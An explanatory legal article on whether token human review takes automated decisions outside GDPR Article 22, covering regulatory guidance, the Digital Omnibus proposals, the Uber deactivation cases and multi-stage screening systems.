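# Token human review and the "solely automated" condition in Article 22 of the GDPR

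## What does Article 22 restrict, and how can a human reviewer take a decision outside it?

Article 22 is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone, such as a bank's software refusing a loan or a recruitment system rejecting an application that nobody has read. The restriction applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation that places a person between the computer's output and the final decision can argue that Article 22 does not apply. It can try this argument even if the person never changes a result. Human involvement that exists on paper but has no actual influence on the result is usually called token review.

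### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22(1) gives the data subject, the person the data is about, "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Such processing expressly includes profiling, which evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as creditworthiness. The right applies where the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her".

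Article 22 therefore applies only if three conditions all hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects, as when an authority withdraws a benefit, or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 of the GDPR (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. A controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, can add a human reviewer to try to take the decision outside the second condition, and so outside Article 22.

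Where all three conditions hold, Article 22(2) still allows the controller to go ahead if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces these exceptions.

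A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). At a minimum, the data subject can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 22(4), even a permitted automated decision may not be based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the data subject has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the controller must have suitable safeguards in place.

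Three information duties in the GDPR depend on Article 22. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when the data come from somewhere else, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks for access. Each requires the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The words "at least in those cases" leave some room to argue for a wider duty, but the firm obligation covers only the automated decisions that Article 22 describes.

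### Two places for a human

A human can enter the process before or after the decision, and the legal effect differs. If an employee genuinely considers the computer's output before deciding what to do, the decision is not solely automated and falls outside Article 22. After a solely automated decision that Article 22 permits, the data subject may demand human intervention under Article 22(3), and the controller must have somebody look at the case. This later review does not take the decision outside Article 22, because the right to it exists only for decisions the article covers.

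The phrase "human intervention" is used for two different things, which makes them easy to confuse. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention", and then mentions "the right to obtain human intervention" as a possible safeguard. It helps to use "involvement" for the human role that keeps the article from applying, and "intervention" for the remedy that the article provides. Involvement has to happen in every case, while intervention is only for people who ask.

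A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its software scores each applicant from 0 to 1,000 and refuses anyone below 600, typically 3,000 people a month.

Suppose first that the software sends out the refusals itself, with no clerk involved. All three conditions of Article 22(1) hold, so the lender needs an exception, most likely the one for contracts. It must tell applicants that the decision is automated and explain the logic behind it, and it needs staff to review contested refusals. If one in twenty refused applicants contests the decision and a proper review takes twenty minutes, staff will have 150 reviews a month, which will take 50 hours.

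Now the lender hires a clerk. On one afternoon a month the clerk opens the list of 3,000 proposed refusals and approves every one. Over four hours, that leaves a little under five seconds for each applicant. The same 3,000 people receive the same answer as before. But if the clerk's approval counts as human involvement, four hours of clicking have replaced 50 hours of review, and much else has gone as well:

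| Duty under the GDPR | No clerk | Clerk, if the approval counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one of the three exceptions, Article 22(2) | Applies | Lapses |
| Offer human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest, Article 22(3) | Applies | Lapses |
| Respect the extra limit on sensitive data, Article 22(4) | Applies | Lapses, though the general rules in Article 9 remain |
| Disclose the automated decision and explain its logic, Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) | Applies | Lapses, at least as a firm duty |
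| Process data lawfully, fairly, transparently and accurately, and be able to prove it, Article 5 | Applies | Applies |
| Have a lawful basis for the processing, Article 6 | Applies | Applies |
| Give applicants access to their data, Article 15 | Applies | Applies |
| Assess the impact of large-scale profiling, Article 35(3)(a) | Applies | Applies |

The duty in the last row still applies when a clerk's involvement takes a lender's decision outside Article 22. Article 35(3)(a) requires an impact assessment for systematic and extensive evaluation of people on which the controller bases significant decisions, and it does not contain the word "solely". The lender also remains subject to other rules. A refused applicant can still ask for a copy of the data, correct an error in it and complain that the scoring is unfair, but loses the right to put the case to a person who must consider it.

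### Two meanings of "loophole"

People who call this arrangement a loophole may have either of two problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

If "solely" means that no human took part in any way, the clerk's clicks are enough to take the decision outside Article 22. The lender then complies with the law, and only the legislature can close the gap.

On one reading, Article 22 covers token review but is hard to enforce. If a decision still rests solely on the score when the clerk reviewing it has no influence, the lender is breaking the law, and the difficulty is finding out. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, took this view and said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

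A lender decides for itself whether its process is solely automated, so a wrong classification is hard for an applicant to detect. Once the lender has concluded that Article 22 does not apply, it sends no notice of automated decision-making and does not explain the logic involved. The applicant gets an ordinary letter of refusal, perhaps with a clerk's name at the bottom, and has little reason to suspect that the decision was automated. The lender also holds the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the time spent on each file and the number of refusals reversed.

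### Where the wording came from

The word "solely" in Article 22 has a precedent in France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under Article 2 of that law, no court decision that assessed human behaviour could rest on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their only basis. French legislators thus had a stricter rule available but chose the weaker one for public offices and companies, so they were not targeting a loan officer who consulted a computer profile.

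Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted the weaker formula but framed it as an individual right. It told member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to a decision with such a basis, whereas the French law had declared that no decision could have one. Article 15 covered only processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or reliability.

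The GDPR removed that last limit, so the rule now covers decisions whether or not they involve profiling. It kept the word "solely", added explicit consent to the exceptions, and made human intervention a minimum safeguard.

### A prohibition, or a right to invoke?

The Directive's change of grammar left lawyers debating for more than twenty years what a "right not to be subject to" a decision meant. It might prohibit controllers from making such decisions unless an exception applies, or it might only let a person object, so that controllers may continue until somebody does. National laws under the Directive adopted both readings. Germany's prohibited the decisions, while the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998 let individuals object to them by written notice.

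In draft guidance of October 2017, the Working Party treated Article 22(1) as a general prohibition. Industry respondents to its consultation objected that the legislature had written "right" and had put the article in the chapter on data subjects' rights, next to the right to object. They had a fair textual point, because the legislature used explicit wording for bans elsewhere. Article 9(1) states that the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and the companion directive on police data, from the same year, uses the language of prohibition for solely automated decisions. The respondents also worried that a ban would cover routine automation to which no customer had ever objected.

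The Working Party kept its position in the final guidance of February 2018. It relied on recital 71, which describes the cases in which solely automated decisions "should be allowed". That phrase makes little sense if they are allowed anyway until someone complains. The exceptions support the same reading, because there would be little reason to require explicit consent if a person's silence were already enough. These structural arguments seem the stronger ones, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition.

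If Article 22 were only a right that applicants had to invoke, the hypothetical lender could refuse all 3,000 applicants automatically and deal with the few who knew enough to object, so it would have little need for the clerk. Under a prohibition, the lender must justify its process from the first refusal, which gives it a reason to use a nominal reviewer.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" with a conditional permission. A controller could base a significant decision solely on automated processing, but only in the three cases Article 22 already allows. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception by removing the argument that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a human could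 have taken the same decision.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed away from the recast in its first compromise draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi listed the new structure of Article 22 among the changes that the Council appeared to have removed, and welcomed its removal.

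In April the Council's presidency circulated an explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), with a second compromise that did amend Article 22. According to the note, the new text keeps Article 22 as a ban with a few exceptions but also keeps its "rights-based nature", so the presidency endorsed both sides of the old dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right. Recital 38 kept the looser contract test. A third draft in May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the data subject's right to the opening of that recital. It also kept the point that, for contracts, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it.

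The member states agreed on their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, White described the mandate's provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but did not mention Article 22. The May draft therefore remains the best guide to the Council's approach to Article 22, though the mandate's wording may differ. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

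None of this directly affects the argument from token review, since the Commission and the Council both kept the "solely automated" condition. The contract test could matter indirectly, because a lender that can easily justify full automation has less need to pretend that a clerk decides. But the lender would still owe its applicants the safeguards in Article 22(3), unless a clerk's approval counted as enough human involvement to take the decision outside Article 22.

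The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier civil liberties draft. Members then tabled amendments, and the privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 of those on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules for its *Ranking* (2026). In October Rudl gave February 2027 as the expected date for a common position, after which Parliament, Council and Commission can begin negotiations.

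That date now looks doubtful. On 7 December the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks in Parliament had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, the largest group. The confederation is lobbying for its own amendments, so it is not a neutral observer. For now, Article 22 as adopted in 2016 remains the law.

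## When does human review count as meaningful?

Article 22 does not define human involvement, so regulators have had to supply a definition. Most start from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which the European Data Protection Board later endorsed. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a controller can still argue that their interpretation of "solely" goes too far.

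### The Working Party's test

The Working Party said that a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no human involvement in the decision process". It added that a controller cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". For example, if an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", those decisions are still solely automated.

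Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider "all the relevant data". A clerk lacks authority if a manager must sign off on every reversal and never does, and lacks competence if they cannot read a credit file. A clerk who sees only a name and a score of 540 does not have the data needed to disagree with the decision.

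The consultation draft of the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) required the reviewer to consider "all the available input and output data", which the final text changed to "relevant" data. The draft wording was demanding, since a scoring model may use hundreds of variables and the reviewer would have had to look at all of them. It was also narrow, because a reviewer could have met the requirement without looking at anything the system had left out, such as an applicant's letter explaining that a missed payment followed a hospital stay. "Relevant" data can include the letter and leave out variables that make no difference, but the controller decides, at least at first, what is relevant.

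Two smaller changes also matter. Both versions give the example of an algorithm that decides on a loan and sends out the answer, without "any meaningful human input" in the draft and without "any prior and meaningful assessment by a human" in the final text. The word "prior" excludes review by staff that happens only after the applicant has received a refusal, because such review is the remedy in Article 22(3) and not involvement in the decision. The Working Party also told controllers to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment. A regulator can ask for that document, although the controller writes it.

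The phrase "actual influence" is hard to apply because it could mean either that the reviewer changes some results or that the reviewer would change a result if the file called for it. A clerk who studies each file for twenty minutes and always agrees with the software, because the software is always right, has influence only in the second sense.

The second reading fits the guidelines better. The Working Party asked that the reviewer be able to change the decision, and treated a recommendation as falling outside Article 22 when a person "reviews and takes account of other factors" before deciding. Under the first reading, a careful reviewer would also, oddly, become a token one as the software improved. But the second reading depends on what a clerk would have done, which is much harder to prove than what the clerk did.

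### Objections to the draft

In *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, the legal scholars Veale and Edwards (2017) were surprised by the scope of the Working Party's draft guidance, which covered little-explored subjects, including the nature of "solely" automated decisions, discrimination, advertising and effects on groups. They wrote that the Working Party sometimes seemed to be "making or extending rules" more than interpreting them. They found only partial clarity, and perhaps some extra confusion, on the right to an explanation and on significant automated decisions about children. The Working Party seemed to them less willing to settle conflicts between the GDPR's recitals and its articles than to explore new areas, but they considered the directions it had chosen particularly important.

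A controller's best argument against the guidelines comes from the complaint that they make rules. The controller can argue that the legislature wrote "solely", and that a decision a clerk has approved is not solely a computer's. The text of Article 22 provides a good answer, because it concerns what a decision is "based" on, not who handled the file. If a clerk approves a refusal after reading only the score, the refusal is still based on the score alone.

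Privacy International's *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines* (2017) supported the rule against fabricated human involvement but asked for a stricter test. The campaign group warned about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Its example was COMPAS, a program some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge formally makes the decision, but the score can determine the outcome, especially if nobody has warned the judge about the program's errors.

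Privacy International argued that reviewers could not always consider all the input and output data in machine learning, and that doing so would not prove meaningful involvement anyway. It wanted reviewers who could tell whether a profile was accurate, fair and free of discrimination, which requires technical understanding and a system that people can interpret and audit. It also agreed with Veale and Edwards that impact assessments were a natural place to examine whether a decision was solely automated. The final guidelines, unlike the draft, include a duty to record human involvement in these assessments.

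Using a model that nobody can interpret does not seem to bring every decision within Article 22. Privacy International asked whether it does, on the ground that no human can review such a decision meaningfully. But a loan officer can assess an applicant's income, debts and payment history without knowing how the software reached its score, and can reach a different answer. The worry is more serious where the reviewer has no independent way to judge the case. For instance, when software flags a customer as a likely fraudster from patterns across millions of transactions, a reviewer who cannot see the pattern can only trust the flag or ignore it.

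In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, raised two concerns about human review, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Users who believe a system is based on maths and data may stop using their own judgement, and complex systems may be too hard to interpret for review to be meaningful.

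### Assessing the reviewer

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has turned the general standard into something closer to a checklist. Its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* starts with competence, by which it means the formal power to change the outcome. (The Working Party called this authority, and used "competence" for skill.) For example, a prison officer may handle a parole file that contains an algorithm's prediction of reoffending, but can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's presence adds no meaningful review.

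The reviewer must also be trained to understand the subject, the software and its limits. For example, only a health professional in the right specialty can seriously dispute an automated diagnosis.

The AEPD also looks at independence and diligence, which the Working Party's short text leaves out. An employer that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it. It may limit how many results they can dispute, or make it bad for their careers to do so. Reviewers may also defer to the system without any pressure. The AEPD therefore recommends continuous checks on the review process and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

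Finally, the reviewer needs a procedure that allows intervention before the decision takes effect, the necessary information, suitable tools and enough time. The information may include contextual facts that the system did not use, which supports a broad reading of "relevant data". To illustrate the need for time, the AEPD gives the example of a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 21 pages a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check properly. The hypothetical lender's clerk has less than five seconds for each applicant, so that review fails for the same reason, regardless of the authority granted in the clerk's contract.

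UK law now contains a version of the test. The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and under the old Article 22 the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* asked whether somebody looks at the automated result before it takes effect and "has discretion to alter it". In its example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and then issues a warning. The ICO treats that as a human decision. The example doesn't cover a manager who has issued a warning after every flag for five years. That manager would still have discretion, but it would be harder to answer the Working Party's question about actual influence.

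The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A British lender therefore cannot argue that any human click is enough, though the EU text still leaves that argument open.

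Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not qualify. The Act also permits most solely automated decisions if the controller provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data, so British controllers have less reason to use a token reviewer. The ICO's *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* uses the same phrase, describing solely automated decisions as those without "any meaningful human involvement". Its example is a social media service whose software disables any account whose score for being a likely bot is above a threshold.

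### Why the override rate cannot settle the question

How often a reviewer reverses the computer depends on the computer's accuracy as well as the reviewer's care, so the number of reversals alone is an unreliable measure of whether the reviewer matters. The following invented figures are for 10,000 cases and exclude mistaken overrides, in which a reviewer reverses a correct result.

| System errs in | Errors | Reviewer catches | Overrides | Override rate |
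|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 500 | 60% | 300 | 3% |
| 0.5% of cases | 50 | 60% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 5% of cases | 500 | 6% | 30 | 0.3% |

If a poor system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and a good one makes 50, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will override 300 decisions from the poor system and 30 from the good one. A reviewer who catches only 6% of errors will also override 30 decisions from the poor system. A regulator who knew only that a company had overturned 30 of 10,000 decisions could not tell whether its reviewer was careful.

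The override rate is even less informative because it also counts mistaken overrides. A clerk who reversed the decisions in 300 randomly chosen files would have the same 3% override rate as the careful reviewer of the poor system, but only about 15 of those reversals would correct an error, and the other 285 would create one. A controller could get this result by setting its staff a quota of overrides in order to look compliant.

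The override rate is still somewhat useful when it is extreme. The hypothetical lender's clerk approved all 3,000 proposed refusals in a month. If the software wrongly refused just 0.5% of those applicants, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would reverse about nine refusals, and the chance of reversing none would be roughly one in 8,000. Zero overrides in 3,000 files therefore suggests that the software is nearly perfect or the clerk is not checking the files. In a batch of 100 files, however, the same reviewer would reverse nothing about three times out of four.

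A better test would measure the share of errors caught. The lender could slip 100 files with known errors into the clerk's queue. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors should find about 60 of them, and the one who catches 6% should find about six, however accurate the software is on real applicants. The lender could also ask a second person to decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. Both tests cost money, but they provide evidence about the reviewer that an override count cannot.

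### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of how professionals handle automated advice. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. For the job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. For the loan, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much of it to pay back. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models included gender and nationality as inputs and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models left both out.

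In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. They saw each applicant's characteristics and how the model had graded them. The researchers also told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

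The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model's advice reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Automation bias may not explain all of this, because the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an earlier Commission account of the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two findings are compatible, since people can follow both models equally often without following either very much.

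These reviewers would have done well on most of the regulators' criteria. They worked in the relevant professions, were completely free to disagree, and could see the data and the reasons for the advice. Their involvement was real, but it did not filter out the discrimination. A controller could therefore meet the legal standard for meaningful involvement under Article 22 without giving applicants much of the protection that human review is supposed to provide.

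The experiment is weaker evidence of how often a bank clerk would reverse a refusal. Participants chose between two people instead of approving or rejecting one. They earned about five euros on average, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, which gave them a reason to care more about performance than fairness. Real employees may feel a similar pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. When the Joint Research Centre published a fuller report in January 2025, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers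 data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Uber's drivers

Two Amsterdam courts have disagreed about how much Uber's human reviewers contributed to decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. Drivers deactivated over suspected fraud argued that software had in effect dismissed them. In March 2021 the District Court rejected their claim under Article 22, accepting Uber's explanation that employees had investigated the fraud signals before the company closed the accounts. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal found that human involvement in this kind of review had been little more than a symbolic act.

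The disagreement seems to be as much about proof as about law. A written procedure that requires staff to investigate will satisfy a court that trusts the company's description, but not one that wants to know what the staff added in each case. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, examined national decisions, including the Uber litigation, and concluded that nominal review fails when it amounts to rubber-stamping "without interpretive criteria or authority to deviate". On that view, a company needs to show how its reviewers were meant to interpret the software's output and that they were free to reject it.

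In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber after finding a "complete absence of human intervention" in its decisions to deactivate drivers. The case followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The French authority, the CNIL, worked on the case with the Dutch one. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

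The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

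Uber disputes part of the factual basis. As Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Uber's reply is stronger on permanent deactivations than on suspensions. The short length of a suspension does not show that anyone looked at the case before the driver lost access to work, and a review afterwards comes too late for that decision. On permanent deactivations, the authority and Uber contradict each other about whether a human took part. If Uber can show that one did, the authority would have to argue that the review was only a token one, and the case would depend on the questions that divided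 the Amsterdam courts. The figure of 126 drivers, about one every three days across Europe, might then count against Uber, which could hardly say that it had too many cases to review each one properly.

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land, the authority's draft argued that assessors must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use that power when the case warrants it.

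Uber has appealed against the fine. The European Data Protection Board noted in its summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that Uber had stopped the violations and that there was no final court decision yet.

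## Which step counts as the decision when a process has several stages?

Many organisations let software sort cases first and have staff review what remains. Even a reviewer with enough authority, skill and time can protect only the people whose files reach them, so software alone can still decide some people's cases.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the computer scientist Reuben Binns and Veale used stylised examples based on real systems to identify five complications in applying Article 22 to processes with several stages. They doubted that courts or regulators could find "clear, fair and consistent interpretations" for many realistic cases.

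A hypothetical employer has ten identical posts and receives 1,000 applications. Its software scores them all and sends rejections to the 800 applicants with the lowest scores. Well-trained recruiters, who are free to ignore the scores, then spend twenty minutes on each of the other 200 files, about 67 hours in total, and hire ten people.

### Selective automation

A person chose everyone the employer hired, but nobody read 800 of the applications. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* calls recruitment decisions "partly automated" if software assists and there has been meaningful human involvement. That label fits the decisions on the other 200 applications, but not the decisions on the 800, because all 67 hours of human review were spent on the 200.

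Binns and Veale argue that human input can be adequate in general while a subset of people gets none. The best answer is to look at each person separately, because Article 22 gives the right to "the data subject" and concerns decisions that affect "him or her". On this reading, the 800 rejections were solely automated and the recruiters' 200 decisions were not.

The CJEU took a similar approach in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about automated analysis of phone and internet records (cited in Adams-Prassl, 2025, *Should we ban automated decisions?*). The court required "individual re-examination" by non-automated means before the authorities took a measure against anyone the analysis had picked out. The case did not concern Article 22, but it shows that the court can require a separate review for each person.

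Suppose the recruiters also check a random 20 of the 800 proposed rejections. If they do so before the letters go out, and can reverse the result, those 20 applicants get a human decision. The other 780 rejections are still solely automated. If the software had wrongly rejected 40 of the 800, the sample would on average contain one of them, and correcting it would leave 39. About 35% of the time, the sample would contain none.

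Sampling is still useful for quality control. If four of the 20 rejections were wrong, the employer would have good reason to stop the letters and read all the files, and then everyone would get a human decision. Without that step, two applicants with the same low score can have different rights because one happened to be in the sample. Although this seems odd, the sampled applicant has already had the human consideration that the other lacks.

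### Where the decision lies

Looking at each person separately works only if it is clear which event is the decision. The employer could argue that the only decision was whom to hire, that its recruiters made it, and that the filter was only preparation. The employer could also argue that the manager who chose to let 200 applications through had rejected the other 800 in advance.

If a manager's choice of cut-off counted as human involvement in each result, no decision would ever be solely automated, because somebody configures every automated system. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, similarly argued that its model's decisions about students' grades in summer 2020, during the pandemic, were not solely automated because teachers had supplied some of the inputs. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* points out that almost every real system uses some human-generated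 inputs, so Ofqual's reading would leave Article 22 with very little to cover.

The single-decision argument is harder to dismiss, because the GDPR does not define "decision". Binns and Veale called this the problem of "locating decisions" and found no easy answers in case law or regulatory guidance. The result for each group of applicants depends on the reading:

| Applicants | The whole process is one decision | Each person's final outcome is a decision | Each influential step can be a decision |
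|---|---|---|---|
| 780 rejected, not sampled | Not solely automated | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| 20 sampled before rejection | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | The score may be a solely automated decision, though the outcome is not |
| 200 assessed by recruiters | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | The score may be a solely automated decision, though the outcome is not |

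Treating the whole process as one decision is least convincing for the 780 rejected applicants, because a rejection letter ends an application regardless of how recruiters handle other people's files the next day. Recital 71's example of online recruitment supports the same conclusion.

### Possible or actual effects

The filter could have rejected any of the 1,000 applications, but it rejected only 800. The employer therefore made 1,000 significant automated decisions if potential effects count, but 800 if only actual effects do. In the second case, the 200 applicants who passed the filter have no claim about that step.

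Counting actual effects makes sense for complaints, since an applicant who passed the screening has little to contest. It works badly for the duty to inform people, because the employer must give notice when it collects the applications, before it knows whom the software will reject. Counting possible effects solves that problem but covers far more decisions. For example, a bank that automatically screens every card payment for fraud and blocks a few customers' accounts would be making a significant decision about every customer who pays by card.

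A compromise would be to base the duty to inform people on possible effects and the right to contest on actual effects. That would be sensible policy, but the GDPR's information duties refer back to the decisions described in Article 22, so courts would have to give the same words two meanings.

Article 22 may also cover decisions with good outcomes. The companion directive on police data restricts automated decisions with an "adverse" legal effect, but the GDPR leaves that word out. Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that Binns and Veale took this difference as a sign that the legislature meant to cover effects "regardless of their valence", good or bad.

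Which step counts as the decision matters for systems that automate only approvals. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing. If the checks produce a hit, staff in the responsible member state decide. Norway's immigration directorate has also automated the approval of some family immigration and citizenship applications and sends the rest to caseworkers. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 covers the automatic approvals, since they have legal effects and no human takes part. On that reading, the article's safeguards apply to people who were approved automatically but not to those refused by a caseworker. People who were approved need the safeguards less, though an approval can still be wrong, for example if it gives someone a shorter permit than they asked for.

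Mike sets a different threshold for significance. Simply not being selected in a transaction doesn't meet it, but a flag or lower ranking that affects a person's later opportunities does. Recital 71 makes the first point hard to apply to recruitment. The second is still useful for an applicant who passes the filter but carries the label "likely to leave within a year" into every later stage.

### Early steps that rule out later outcomes

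So far, every applicant who passed the filter could still get any of the ten jobs. Suppose instead that four of the jobs are permanent and six are temporary, and the software sorts the 200 applicants into one pile for each type. The recruiter with the temporary pile reads each file carefully and can hire or reject the applicant, but cannot offer a permanent job. Although a human makes the final decision about these applicants, the software alone has ruled out the better outcome for them.

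Binns and Veale described systems that triage human decisions. The software profiles and categorises a new case, and the category determines "the future decision pathway". One of Palmiotto's examples from British immigration control is a "visa streaming" tool that the Home Office used from 2015 to 2020. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave more scrutiny to those rated riskier. Applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to fail. The Home Office said it used the tool only to allocate applications, not to decide them. It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a challenge from two campaigning organisations.

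More human attention was a disadvantage for those applicants. It is also a disadvantage for couples rated as high risk by a tool that the Home Office has used since 2019 to find sham marriages. These couples can face interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Even if officials later allow them to marry, they have already been through the investigation, so asking only who made the final decision misses a serious earlier effect.

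Other triage only determines which official handles a case. Britain's settlement scheme for EU citizens, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, used automated tools to send complex cases to more senior caseworkers. Palmiotto concludes that this is not a solely automated decision, because humans are too involved in what follows, but warns that putting a case in the wrong category can still do harm, as it can in a hospital emergency room. The European Commission has been less concerned about such systems, reasoning that officials who received the wrong cases would redirect them.

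A practical test is therefore whether the person at the later stage can reverse the software's decision. A recruiter who can return a rejected file to consideration can restore the applicant's chance. But recruiters may have this power and never use it, just as a clerk may never use the power to reverse a refusal. Recruiters who never see the 800 rejected files have no reason to look for a good one among them.

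### What a check of the last step misses

A regulator who inspected the recruiters' work would find 200 well-documented assessments. It might also find no sign of discrimination. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women applied, and that the two groups were equally qualified:

| Stage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 500 |
| Passed the software's filter | 140 | 60 |
| Hired by the recruiters | 7 | 3 |
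| Share hired of those the recruiters saw | 5% | 5% |
| Share hired of all who applied | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The recruiters hired men and women who passed the filter at the same rate, but a man who applied was more than twice as likely as a woman to get a job. All of the difference came from the filter, so adding another recruiter or giving the existing ones more time would not change it.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, thought this focus on the final decision was perhaps the most important of the five complications. Earlier automated steps shape the choices available to the final decision-maker, largely out of sight. In her example, software estimates how much a person is willing to pay, and staff use the estimate in decisions about insurance, housing, credit or recruitment. Because a human makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply,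 even though automation bias may lead that human to follow the estimate.

The employer's impact assessment should cover the filter as well as the recruiters, but it gives a rejected woman no one to appeal to. Hildebrandt adds that the patterns behind such systems are often not personal data. A rule that people who frequently change jobs tend to leave early describes a group, and Article 22 matters partly because it protects the individual when someone applies the rule to them.

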